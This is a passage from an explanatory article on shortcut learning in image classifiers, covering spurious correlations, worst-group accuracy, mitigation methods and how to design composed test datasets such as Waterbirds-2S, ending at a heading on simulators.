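# Synthetic, simulated and adversarial tests for shortcut learning

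## What shortcuts are, and what a fixed benchmark can show

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model bases its answers on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data, rather than on the feature that makes the answer right. The model scores well on data that resembles its training data but fails when the two features don't occur together. Researchers have found this problem in image recognition, language processing, robotics and medicine.

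In a well-known study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

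A good part of the network's AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on that test set. The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH's.

It could easily do that. A second network, which the team trained to name the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the scans from these two systems. Heatmaps showed that it responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the field of view. These heatmaps are for the hospital-naming network, so later accounts tend to go a little beyond the evidence when they say that the pneumonia classifier responded to the token instead of the lungs. Even the hospital-naming network did not need the token. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions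 of an NIH scan were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty, so painting over the token would probably have changed little.

In the study's most telling experiment, Zech and colleagues set the correlation between hospital and pneumonia themselves. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the gap between these last two scores is far too wide to be due to chance.

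### The terms

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that the model relies on, such as the hospital in this example. Some authors use "shortcut" for the decision rule instead of the feature. The core feature is what defines the right answer. Here it is the state of the lungs. In a popular toy problem, classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds, it is the bird, not the background.

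*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) divides spurious correlations by origin into world-induced and sampling-induced. The correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds is world-induced, because waterbirds do spend more time near water. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation is sampling-induced, an accident of how the pictures were collected.

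Whether a feature is spurious depends on the classifier's intended use, whichever of the two origins the feature has. Steinmann and colleagues point out that someone who wants to sort pictures by habitat should treat the background as the relevant feature and the bird as the distraction. In medicine, doctors insert chest tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so the tubes often appear in scans labelled as showing one. A classifier that detects the tube might do well at every hospital in the country, since every hospital treats collapsed lungs that way. It would still be useless in an emergency department, where the patient has no tube yet. The tube is therefore not a core feature for that use, even if it is a stable predictor across hospitals.

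The strength of the link between a feature and the label also doesn't determine whether the feature is spurious. Some definitions describe a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, but Steinmann and colleagues object that a feature can be spurious even when it agrees with the label in every training example.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

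$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's answer to input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the label and $\ell$ measures the error. Nothing in the formula mentions shortcuts. To see them, one divides the data into groups. A group $g=(y,a)$ holds all examples that share a label $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

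$$\text{Acc}_{\text{wg}}(\theta)=\min_{g}\ \Pr\big[f_\theta(x)=y \mid g\big].$$

Average accuracy, by contrast, weights each group by its share $p_g$ of the data: $\text{Acc}_{\text{avg}}=\sum_g p_g\,\text{Acc}_g$. Suppose the background agrees with the bird in 95% of the images (a correlation strength, written $\rho$, of 0.95), and a model goes almost entirely by the background. On 1,000 test images with the same make-up, an invented but typical result would be:

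| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 472 | 99.4% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| All images | 1,000 | 945 | 94.5% |

A second model relies on the bird and classifies 94% of each group correctly, so its worst-group accuracy is 94%. Its average accuracy is half a percentage point lower than the first model's.

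Real networks come close to this. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network by ERM on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land and water backgrounds. When they stopped training early, the network reached 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% accuracy on its worst group. When they trained it until it fitted every training image, it reached 97.3% and 60.0%. Average accuracy rose by less than four points while worst-group accuracy rose by more than fifty, so "the ERM baseline" can differ greatly between papers depending on how long the network was trained.

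Worst-group accuracy can also miss shortcuts, because it depends on how someone chose the groups. If the model in the table had relied on a photographer's signature instead of the background, grouping the images by background might not have revealed the problem.

### What the data cannot settle

Standard practice is to split one pool of data at random into training and test sets. The test set then has the same group shares $p_g$ as the training set, so examples where the shortcut fails have a weight of only $1-\rho$ in the average score. At $\rho=1$ there are no such examples, and no way of scoring the test set can distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule.

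Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that task perfectly: use the shape, use the position, or count the white pixels (the moons are smaller). The network learned to use position and did very well on a test set with the same layout, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes appeared in other places.

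Testing on new data from another source often exposes shortcuts. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that their COVID-19 classifiers lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from another source, and that building a training set from hospitals in a single region gave no protection. But this kind of test misses any shortcut that also works on the outside data, as the chest tube would.

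Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no method can work out which feature is spurious from inputs and labels alone. Their example has a binary label $Y$ and two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Two quite different processes each produce data in which both features match the label in exactly 63.75% of cases, only $X_1$ matches in 11.25%, only $X_2$ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

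In the first process, $X_1$ is the cause. The label follows it 75% of the time, and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of the label, right 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other, so 85% overall. Both features match the label with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. In the second process, $X_2$ is the cause. The label follows it 85% of the time, and $X_1$ is the noisy copy, right 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, so 75% overall. The probability that both match is again 0.6375, and the other three combinations of matching and not matching are also equally likely under both processes. The merged data therefore can't show which process produced it, and a model that picks one feature will have picked the non-causal one under one of the two processes. By the general theorem, any data of this sort with a spurious correlation could also have come from another process with a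 different set of causal features.

Lin and colleagues then built both worlds out of handwritten digits, with shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. At test time the noisy copy matched the label only 10% of the time. Of the four methods they compared, only IRM (described below) was told which half of the data each example came from. The others were ERM; LfF, which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong; and EIIL, which estimates the halves from a first model's behaviour.

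| Method | Test accuracy, shape is the cause | Test accuracy, colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with the halves given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does well in the first column and very badly in the second, though its training data had the same distribution in both. It has a built-in assumption about which feature is spurious, and that assumption happens to be correct for the usual benchmark. A method may still do well in practice if its assumption usually holds, but a good score on one dataset does not show that it does.

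### The main mitigation methods

The theorem gives a useful way to read the methods for reducing shortcut reliance: each must get the missing knowledge from somewhere.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) uses a group label on every training example to minimize the average loss of the worst group, $\max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Sagawa and colleagues found that it needs strong regularization or early stopping to work well, because a large network can otherwise fit every group in training and still fail on new examples from the rare groups.

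*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduced JTT, which trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples repeated many times. JTT needs group labels only on a small validation set for tuning, and across four datasets it closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and GroupDRO. It assumes that the first model's mistakes fall mostly where the shortcut fails. If the first model relies on the core feature, JTT will give extra weight to the wrong examples.

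Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a trained network, on data with groups of equal size. This can work only if the earlier layers already compute the core feature.

Invariance penalties, the best known of which is IRM (invariant risk minimization), favour features for which the same final classifier works best in every source of training data. They require each example to be labelled with its source, and the spurious link must vary between sources.

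The last approach, training on edited data, adds copies of training examples in which a person or program has changed the suspected shortcut but kept the label. Choosing the edits requires knowledge of the shortcut, and a shortcut that no edit changes remains as useful to the model as before.

### The limits of fixed benchmarks

Researchers have compared these methods mostly on a few ready-made datasets. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 56 show a waterbird on land. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has 162,770 training images, and the usual task is to classify whether the person is blond. Gender is the spurious feature, and the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men.

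Both have two classes and one well-known shortcut. They therefore test whether a method can remove a shortcut that has already been identified, which is easier than the problem most users face. Even some methods presented as not needing the shortcut identified in advance rely on that knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that JTT and its relatives depend on group-labelled validation data, which reflects the known shortcut, to set their parameters.

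Waterbirds also leaves little room for improvement. Sagawa and colleagues already reported 90.5% worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO with an adjustment for group size, and 91.4% (standard deviation 1.1 points) after a wider search over settings. Two methods that both score in the low nineties are therefore hard to rank. Geirhos and colleagues require a good test to be one that most current models struggle with.

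Even a clear difference in scores would not show what each method had fixed. Suppose two methods both raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90%. One may have made the model less sensitive to backgrounds in particular, while the other may have made it less dependent on whatever feature is easiest to learn. The two models would then behave differently on a dataset with a second shortcut, and combining the methods would help only in some cases.

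The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), calls for simulated environments, adversarial and synthetic datasets, and diagnostic tools that could tell such cases apart. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture.) According to the survey, most benchmarks probe a narrow set of predefined correlations and may hide a model's weakness to others, so a claim of robustness may hold only for the benchmark used to support it. The survey adds that more systematic evaluation would help show whether mitigation methods address "the same or distinct failure modes". It presents this as an open direction and does not supply the tests.

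Such tests need an evaluation environment, which is a generator or collection from which testers can draw test sets with chosen correlations. The simplest kind is the composed dataset, made by combining parts of existing images and choosing how often each part appears with each label. Simulators render scenes from a specification, so testers can change the lighting or the viewpoint and keep everything else fixed. Image-generating models can produce or edit realistic pictures that no simulator could render, but they may change the correct answer along with the shortcut. Adversarial test sets collect or construct inputs that existing models get wrong. For language models, and for the reward models that score their answers during training, testers edit texts or generate them from templates and rules.

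## Choosing the shortcuts and composing a dataset that contains them

Before creating or editing any images, the designer of a composed dataset chooses a core feature and decides how many shortcuts to add, how often each should agree with the label, and how easy each should be to learn. The designer also decides whether the test images will reverse the correlation between shortcut and label or only remove it, and whether to put the shortcut in the training data or only add it to the inputs of a trained model.

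### The core feature

Low worst-group accuracy can come from shortcuts or from a hard task, because even a model that ignored every shortcut could do no better than the core feature allows. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) separated the two causes on a dataset of small cat and dog photographs with four planted shortcuts. An ordinarily trained network was right on 99.2% of test images with the same make-up as the training data, and on 0.0% of the worst group. Alavi then trained the same kind of network on images whose four shortcuts were random, and therefore useless. Worst-group accuracy rose to 70.9%, while accuracy on the ordinary test images fell to 73.0%. Most of the remaining errors come from the difficulty of telling cats from dogs at 32 by 32 pixels, so they shouldn't be counted against a mitigation method. Designers can find the ceiling of any composed dataset by training on a version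 with randomized shortcuts, and a score is hard to interpret without that ceiling.

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) recommend using more than two classes, since a guess between two is right half the time, and choosing classes that resemble each other. Their dataset of AI-generated dog pictures has four breeds in equal numbers. Waterbirds, by contrast, has far more landbirds than waterbirds, and Lynch and colleagues cite work by Idrissi and others in which balancing the classes alone removed most of its difficulty. On a dataset like that, a method could seem to have stopped a model relying on backgrounds when it had mostly corrected for the unequal class sizes.

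### How many shortcuts, and how strong

A dataset needs at least two shortcuts to show whether a repair aimed at one leaves the other in place, or even makes the model rely on it more. But each extra shortcut makes some kinds of example much rarer.

Take 10,000 training images with two shortcuts, a background that agrees with the label in 95% of them and a watermark that agrees in 90%. Suppose also that the two are independent given the label, which means that among images of one class, knowing the background tells you nothing about the watermark. The shares then multiply:

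| Background | Watermark | Share of images | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | 8,550 |
| disagrees | agrees | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 | 450 |
| agrees | disagrees | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 | 950 |
| disagrees | disagrees | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 50 |

Each row is a flip group. With $k$ shortcuts of strengths $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_k$, the group in which exactly the shortcuts in the set $F$ disagree with the label has the share

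$$\Pr(G_F)=\prod_{j\in F}(1-\rho_j)\prod_{j\notin F}\rho_j .$$

The 50 images in the last row are the only ones that a model can't classify correctly using either shortcut, and each of the two classes has about 25 of them. GroupDRO has to estimate the loss of each of those groups from 25 images, which a large network can easily memorize. If DFR draws its equal-sized groups from this pool, it can keep only 25 images from each of the eight combinations of label, background and watermark, or 200 of the 10,000. Accuracy measured on 50 test images is also imprecise. If a model gets 80% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

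These counts assume independence, which the two values of $\rho$ don't guarantee. If every image with the wrong background also had the wrong watermark, the strengths would still be 0.95 and 0.90, but 500 images would have both flipped and none would have only the background flipped. It could also be that no images have both flipped. A dataset's description should therefore include the count for every combination, or at least how the designer sampled the shortcuts.

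With $k$ shortcuts there are $2^k$ flip groups, or twice as many if the two classes are counted separately. Alavi's cat and dog dataset has 8,000 training images and four shortcuts, each at $\rho=0.95$ and independent given the label. By the formula, about 6,516 images should have every shortcut aligned. A group with two particular shortcuts flipped should have about 18 images, a group with three flipped should have about one, and the group with all four flipped should have 0.05. The dataset would need 8 million images for the expected size of that last group to reach 50.

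Several groups in that training set are empty, so GroupDRO could not use them. It reached 34.4% worst-group accuracy, with wide variation between runs, and JTT reached 0.2%. The dataset's design partly explains these low scores, since both methods need examples where the shortcuts fail and the training set has almost none of the most informative ones. DFR's score of 43.6% was limited instead by the model's earlier layers, which DFR leaves unchanged and which had learned little about cats and dogs. DFR had plenty of examples from every group, because Alavi gave it validation images made with random shortcuts.

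Lowering $\rho$ would put more images in the rare groups. At $\rho=0.72$, about 50 of the 8,000 images would have all four shortcuts flipped. But the shortcuts would be weaker, and the network might not rely on all of them. Setting $\rho=1$ leaves every group but one empty. This rules out any method that learns from exceptions, but it suits an experiment on which feature a network will rely on.

The designer can also vary $\rho$ within the training data, which invariance methods such as IRM require. Lynch and colleagues therefore split their one-to-one training data into two halves, and show each breed against its usual background in 97% of the pictures in one half and 87% in the other.

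### One-to-one and many-to-many correlations

In the example above, each shortcut has two values and each value goes with one class. Lynch and colleagues call such a pairing of single values with single classes one-to-one. Let $S$ be the spurious attribute, with values $s_1,\dots,s_K$, and let $C$ be the class, with the same number of values $c_1,\dots,c_K$. Write $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ for a variable that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The correlation is one-to-one, and the test reverses it, if for every $i$

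$$\text{corr}_{\text{train}}\big(\mathbb{1}(S=s_i),\mathbb{1}(C=c_i)\big)>0,\qquad \text{corr}_{\text{test}}\big(\mathbb{1}(S=s_i),\mathbb{1}(C=c_i)\big)<0 .$$

In one of their designs, 97% of the bulldogs in the first half of the training data appear in a jungle. The other three breeds are paired in the same way with mountains (the dachshunds), snow and desert, and the remaining 3% of every breed are on a beach. The correlation between "jungle" and "bulldog" in that half is 0.98. In the test data, the breeds swap backgrounds, and all the bulldogs are on mountains. A classifier that uses only the background would get every test picture wrong, but the correlation between "jungle" and "bulldog" is only about −0.33, because with four classes, the absence of a jungle is weak evidence that the dog is a bulldog.

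In a many-to-many correlation, groups of values go with groups of classes. Split the attribute values into two sets $\mathcal{S}_1$ and $\mathcal{S}_2$, and the classes into $\mathcal{C}_1$ and $\mathcal{C}_2$. Lynch and colleagues require, for $j=1,2$,

$$\text{corr}_{\text{train}}\big(\mathbb{1}(S\in\mathcal{S}_j),\mathbb{1}(C\in\mathcal{C}_j)\big)=1,\qquad \text{corr}_{\text{test}}\big(\mathbb{1}(S\in\mathcal{S}_j),\mathbb{1}(C\in\mathcal{C}_j)\big)=-1 .$$

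For example, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear in deserts and on mountains. At test time, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds.

In the one-to-one case, a network can classify nearly all the training pictures correctly from the background alone. In the many-to-many case, the background narrows four breeds to two, so a network that used only the background would be right half the time in training. To do better, it has to learn only enough about dogs to separate a bulldog from a dachshund and a labrador from a corgi. If it learns just that and relies on the background for the rest, it will misclassify every test picture, because the background will narrow the options to the wrong two breeds.

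"Many-to-many" describes how the values of a spurious attribute pair with the labels, not how many shortcuts a dataset contains. The dog pictures have one spurious attribute, the background, with several values. A dataset with a spurious background and a spurious watermark has two attributes, each of which can be one-to-one with the label.

### How predictive a shortcut is, and how easy it is to learn

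The correlation strength $\rho$ alone does not determine whether a network will rely on a shortcut. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* with a training set in which any one cue is enough to label every image correctly. In this "diagonal" set, class 1 always has the first colour, shape and size, class 2 always has the second of each, and so on. The test images mix these values. If an image has the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, the network's answer shows which cue it used.

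They tested each network on all combinations of cue values and gave it one score per cue, counting an answer as correct if it matched that cue's class. With three classes, a network that relies wholly on colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue. On DSprites, a set of simple shapes to which the team added colours, three quite different types of network all scored close to 100% for colour. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, and this order held over ten random starts. When the researchers left the dominant cue out of the design, the networks relied instead on size for the shapes and gender for the faces.

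A dataset composed from photographs may contain shortcuts that nobody has labelled. In the face experiment, the three labelled cues together couldn't account for the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal images, and Scimeca and colleagues conclude that the faces probably contained another shortcut.

With equal predictivity, the preference for colour has to come from something else. Scimeca and colleagues explain it by simplicity: colour takes a shorter description than shape, and far more settings of a network's parameters compute simple rules than complicated ones. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use the word "availability" for how easily a network can extract a feature, and they varied it separately from predictivity. Their simplest data have two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature, each of which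 leans positive for one class and negative for the other. The input is

$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c ,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Changing $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut larger in the input without changing how often it is right.

Because the shortcut in such data carries real information about the label, even an optimal classifier uses it to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much a network's answers followed the shortcut rather than the core feature, then subtracted the same measure for the statistically optimal classifier. When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the larger feature than the optimal classifier did. When the shortcut was large enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even though it was less predictive. With a shortcut that was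 correct 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature, this excess reliance on the shortcut was greater in deeper networks.

A theorem in the same paper gives the trade-off in a simplified case. Let $\mu_i$ be the distance of feature $i$'s class averages from zero, which grows with its predictivity, and let $a_i$ be its scale. A linear network's sensitivity to the two features doesn't depend on their scales. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the most common kind of non-linear unit, is more sensitive to feature 1 whenever

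$$a_1\mu_1>a_2\mu_2 .$$

A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to $\mu=1.28$ and 0.85 to $\mu=1.04$, so by this rule the network is biased toward the less predictive feature once that feature's scale is about 1.24 times that of the other. The proof assumes a very wide network and approximates the ReLU function, and the rule gives only the direction of the bias, so 1.24 is not a safe figure for setting a dataset's parameters. But because the rule depends on the product of scale and $\mu$, it explains why a designer can't reason from $\rho$ alone.

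The effect also occurs in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a smaller square, with the colour of each encoding one feature. A standard image network relied too much on the circle even when it was the less predictive of the two. In Waterbirds images, they held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and raised the background's, and the network's accuracy on mismatched images fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour all made the network more accurate on mismatched images, even though the correlation stayed the same.

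Size and simplicity may be only part of the explanation. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti jointly study several common hypotheses about when spurious correlations arise, using synthetic data generated from causal graphs. (A causal graph shows which variables influence which, and data can be generated from it by sampling each variable after its causes.) In their view, mitigation methods built on one hypothesis at a time have failed to beat simple ERM baselines.

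If a designer can't predict how easy a shortcut will be, they can measure it. Alavi trains an ordinary network, switches one shortcut to its other value without changing the rest of the image, and records the average change in the gap between the network's two output scores. In the cat and dog data, all four shortcuts had $\rho=0.95$, yet switching the corner patch changed the gap by about 7.5 and the coloured border by about 7.4, while the colour tint and the faint striped pattern changed it by only about 3.6 each. One run is not enough for this measurement, because in one of the five training runs the network barely used the stripes (0.16).

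The measurement also depends on the network. Scimeca and colleagues found much the same order in all their architectures, but results on Alavi's two-shortcut bird dataset differed between models. A ResNet-50 relied much more on the background than on the watermark (4.4 against 2.6), whereas a fine-tuned CLIP model, originally trained on pairs of images and captions, relied on both about equally. So designers should name the model when they describe a shortcut as "easy".

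### What the test does with the correlation

Suppose a model is right on 99% of the images where the background agrees with the label and on 6% of those where it doesn't. Its accuracy on a test set depends on $\rho_{\text{test}}$, the share of test images in which they agree:

$$\text{Acc}=0.99\,\rho_{\text{test}}+0.06\,(1-\rho_{\text{test}}).$$

At $\rho_{\text{test}}=0.95$, as in training, the model scores about 94%. It scores 52.5% when the test removes the correlation by assigning backgrounds evenly, and 15.3% when the test reverses the correlation, with agreement in only 10% of images. Because the same model produces all three scores, average accuracies from tests with different values of $\rho_{\text{test}}$ can't be compared.

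Reversal gives the largest drop in accuracy, but it can also give a high score to a model that has learned the opposite rule. A model that was right on 99% of the mismatched images and 6% of the matched ones would score about 90% on the reversed test. Overcorrection does occur. Alavi trained one model on edited images that included some with the wrong bird pasted in, and it did worse where both shortcuts agreed with the label (85.6%) than where both disagreed (91.3%). Reporting a separate score for every group avoids the problem, and $\rho_{\text{test}}$ then affects only the number of images used for each score.

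All of this requires the designer to control the training data. A designer who plants the shortcut knows its strength, and can raise $\rho$ from 0.5 and watch the model's reliance on it grow. However, the results apply to models trained on that dataset and provide little evidence about a model that is already deployed.

To test a model that is already trained, the designer adds the suspected shortcut to test inputs, or alters it where it already appears, and checks whether the model's answers change. The designer usually doesn't know how strong the shortcut was in the original training data. Accuracy may also drop for other reasons, such as a watermark covering part of the object, so the test needs a control edit that covers as much of the image but has no link to any class.

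The wording of the task can also affect accuracy. Alavi ran CLIP on the bird dataset without training it, giving it only a written description of each class. For one version of the model, worst-group accuracy was 73.6% when the descriptions mentioned species, 46.3% with the plain class names and 32.8% when the wording referred to habitats. A habitat prompt more or less describes the background, so the 32.8% reflects the prompt as much as the model.

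### How the standard datasets are made

The composed datasets in common use differ mainly in what they paste or paint, and in how closely the result resembles a photograph.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Agreement with the label in training | Agreement in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | colour of the digit | 80% and 90%, in two halves | 10% |
| Decoy MNIST | shade of a corner patch | 100% | random |
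| Waterbirds | background | 95% | 50% |
| UrbanCars | background; second object | 95% each | 50% each |
| ImageNet-W | watermark | not planted | the same watermark on every image |
| Waterbirds-2S | background; watermark | 95%; 90% | every combination |

Colored MNIST is built from MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues, who introduced it together with IRM, made the digits 0 to 4 one class and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random and coloured each digit red or green according to the resulting label. The shape therefore gives the right answer only 75% of the time, and colour predicts the label better in training. Relying on colour is statistically sensible here, which makes it a different failure from relying on the background when the bird itself almost always gives the right answer. Lynch and colleagues consider the dataset too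 simple to represent the complex backgrounds of real photographs.

Decoy MNIST keeps all ten digits and adds a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In training, the shade of the square encodes the digit. The square is separate from the digit, so testers can also check whether a heatmap of the network's decision highlights the corner.

The birds in Waterbirds come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with hand-drawn outlines, and the backgrounds come from a collection called Places. Alavi found a small error in the original script, which searches for waterbird names anywhere in the species name. "Tern" therefore matches "Western", so the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee count as waterbirds. This raises the share of waterbirds from 21.1% to about 23%. The error probably changes few published conclusions, but a network that relies entirely on the bird has to learn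 to classify two landbird species as waterbirds, as exceptions.

UrbanCars, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a second shortcut. The task is to classify cars as urban or country by their type. Each car appears on an urban or country background, next to an urban object such as a fire hydrant or a country one such as a cow. If the background and the object each matched the car's class in 95% of images, independently of each other, both would mismatch in only 25 images in 10,000.

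The same researchers made ImageNet-W to test models that are already trained. They had noticed that ImageNet classifiers associate a watermark in Chinese characters with the class "carton", apparently because many training photographs of cartons carry one. ImageNet-W adds such a watermark to every validation image so that researchers can compare a model's accuracy with and without it.

SpuCo is a software package that includes a generator for placing colours behind MNIST digits. The user can separately set how strongly the colour correlates with the label, which controls how predictive it is, and how much of the background it fills, which controls how easy it is to learn. The package also includes animal photographs for tests on natural images.

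Waterbirds-2S, Alavi's extension of Waterbirds, uses the two strengths worked through above. The birds and scenes come from the same collections as in Waterbirds, and a corrected script matches whole words in the species names. The second shortcut is a watermark that reads "© PHOTOSTOCK" in white letters at 60% opacity, with a thin dark shadow, at a random position. It covers about 189 by 21 pixels, or 8% of a 224-by-224 image. Backgrounds and watermarks are independent given the label.

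Setting aside the test birds leaves fewer than 6,000 of the 11,788 birds for training and validation. Even if all of them went into training, the expected number of images with both shortcuts flipped would be only about 30, including about six of waterbirds. Alavi discloses that AI assistants helped write the code that composes the dataset, so anyone who reuses it should look through a sample of the images first.

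### Testing every flip group

A test set drawn from the same distribution would have the same shortage. Of the 5,794 birds in the Waterbirds-2S test set, about 29 would have both the wrong background and the wrong watermark. But the dataset's parts are separate files, so the test set doesn't have to keep the training proportions. Alavi places every test bird in all four flip groups, which gives 23,176 images. For a model that is right 80% of the time, this shrinks the margin of error on the rarest group from about 15 percentage points to about one.

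Composing the dataset also makes the groups easier to compare. In CelebA, the blond men differ from the blond women in many ways besides gender, such as age, lighting and pose, and any of these could cause a gap in accuracy. In Waterbirds-2S, the same birds appear in each group and only the background and the watermark change, so one can check for each bird whether the background, the watermark or the two together changed the model's answer.

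With more shortcuts, it becomes important to flip them in pairs and triples too. In the cat and dog data, ordinary networks mostly kept at least 93% accuracy when a single shortcut disagreed with the label, because the other three still agreed with it. A tester who flipped one shortcut at a time would have concluded that the networks were fairly robust, although their worst-group accuracy was 0%. Alavi re-rendered all 2,000 test images for each of the 16 flip groups, which is easy when a program draws the shortcuts but impossible with most collected photographs.

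Standard training code randomly crops and mirrors images, which can cut off a corner patch or reverse the lettering of a watermark, so in the cat and dog data Alavi crops and mirrors the animal first and draws the shortcuts afterwards. Shortcuts can also overlap. The corner patch in that data covers one corner of the coloured border, and if it had covered most of the border, "border flipped" would have meant very little.

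### Pasting traces and shortcuts that are too easy

A cut-out bird rarely fits its new scene perfectly. Its edge may be too sharp, or the light may come from the wrong side. If these flaws are equally common in both classes, they don't predict the label, though they make the images less like real photographs. They become a shortcut when they differ between the classes. Waterbirds are mostly photographed near water, so an outline drawn slightly too wide could leave a fringe of water around the bird. The fringe would still be there after the bird was pasted onto a forest, and a network might score well on "waterbird on land" by detecting it.

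To check whether the pasted edge reveals the bird's class, one can blank out the bird, leave the edge and train a classifier on what remains. If the scenes were assigned at random, the classifier should do no better than always guessing the more common class. All images should also be processed the same way. If only the mismatched images were composites and the matched ones were untouched photographs, signs of pasting would reveal which group an image belongs to.

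The same rule applies to edits at test time. One of Alavi's experiments included 30 placebo edits, which replaced something with another example of the same kind, such as one water scene with another. When compared with small changes in brightness and a slight blur, 10 of the 30 appeared to reveal a shortcut. Alavi had picked images on which the model was unusually confident or unsure, and any large change tends to move such scores. When the comparison was instead a placebo of the same kind, the false findings disappeared.

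A shortcut can also be so easy to learn that the dataset can't be used to compare methods. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) discusses an extreme case, unlearnable examples, which are training images with small added patterns that make a model perform very poorly on clean test data. Researchers believe these patterns work as shortcuts because they are so easy to learn. A test built with them would show that a network can fail, but almost every method would score near the bottom.

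The cat and dog data come close to this. Each of the four shortcuts is easier for the network to learn than the animal, so removing only some of them barely helps. Alavi trained networks with each of the 16 possible subsets of the shortcuts randomized, and worst-group accuracy stayed near zero for 13 of them. By that measure alone, a method that removes three shortcuts can look no better than one that removes none. Accuracy on the separate flip groups and the size of the model's errors still show a difference, but with weaker shortcuts, worst-group accuracy would have shown it too.

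Alavi adjusted the shortcuts before the main experiments. With the original tint and stripes, the order in which networks relied on the four shortcuts changed from run to run. Halving the strength of both made the order steadier. The watermark in Waterbirds-2S had to be strengthened instead. At 35% opacity and without a shadow, flipping it changed the gap between the network's scores by only 1.17, compared with 4.44 for the background. Flipping the final version changed the gap by 2.57.

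Such tuning is reasonable, since a shortcut that no network uses is useless as a test. But it fits the dataset to the network used for tuning, here a single run of a ResNet-50. Ordinary training therefore scores low on Waterbirds-2S partly because of how the dataset was designed, and the score doesn't indicate how often real watermarks mislead real classifiers.

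## Testing in rendered scenes and simulators

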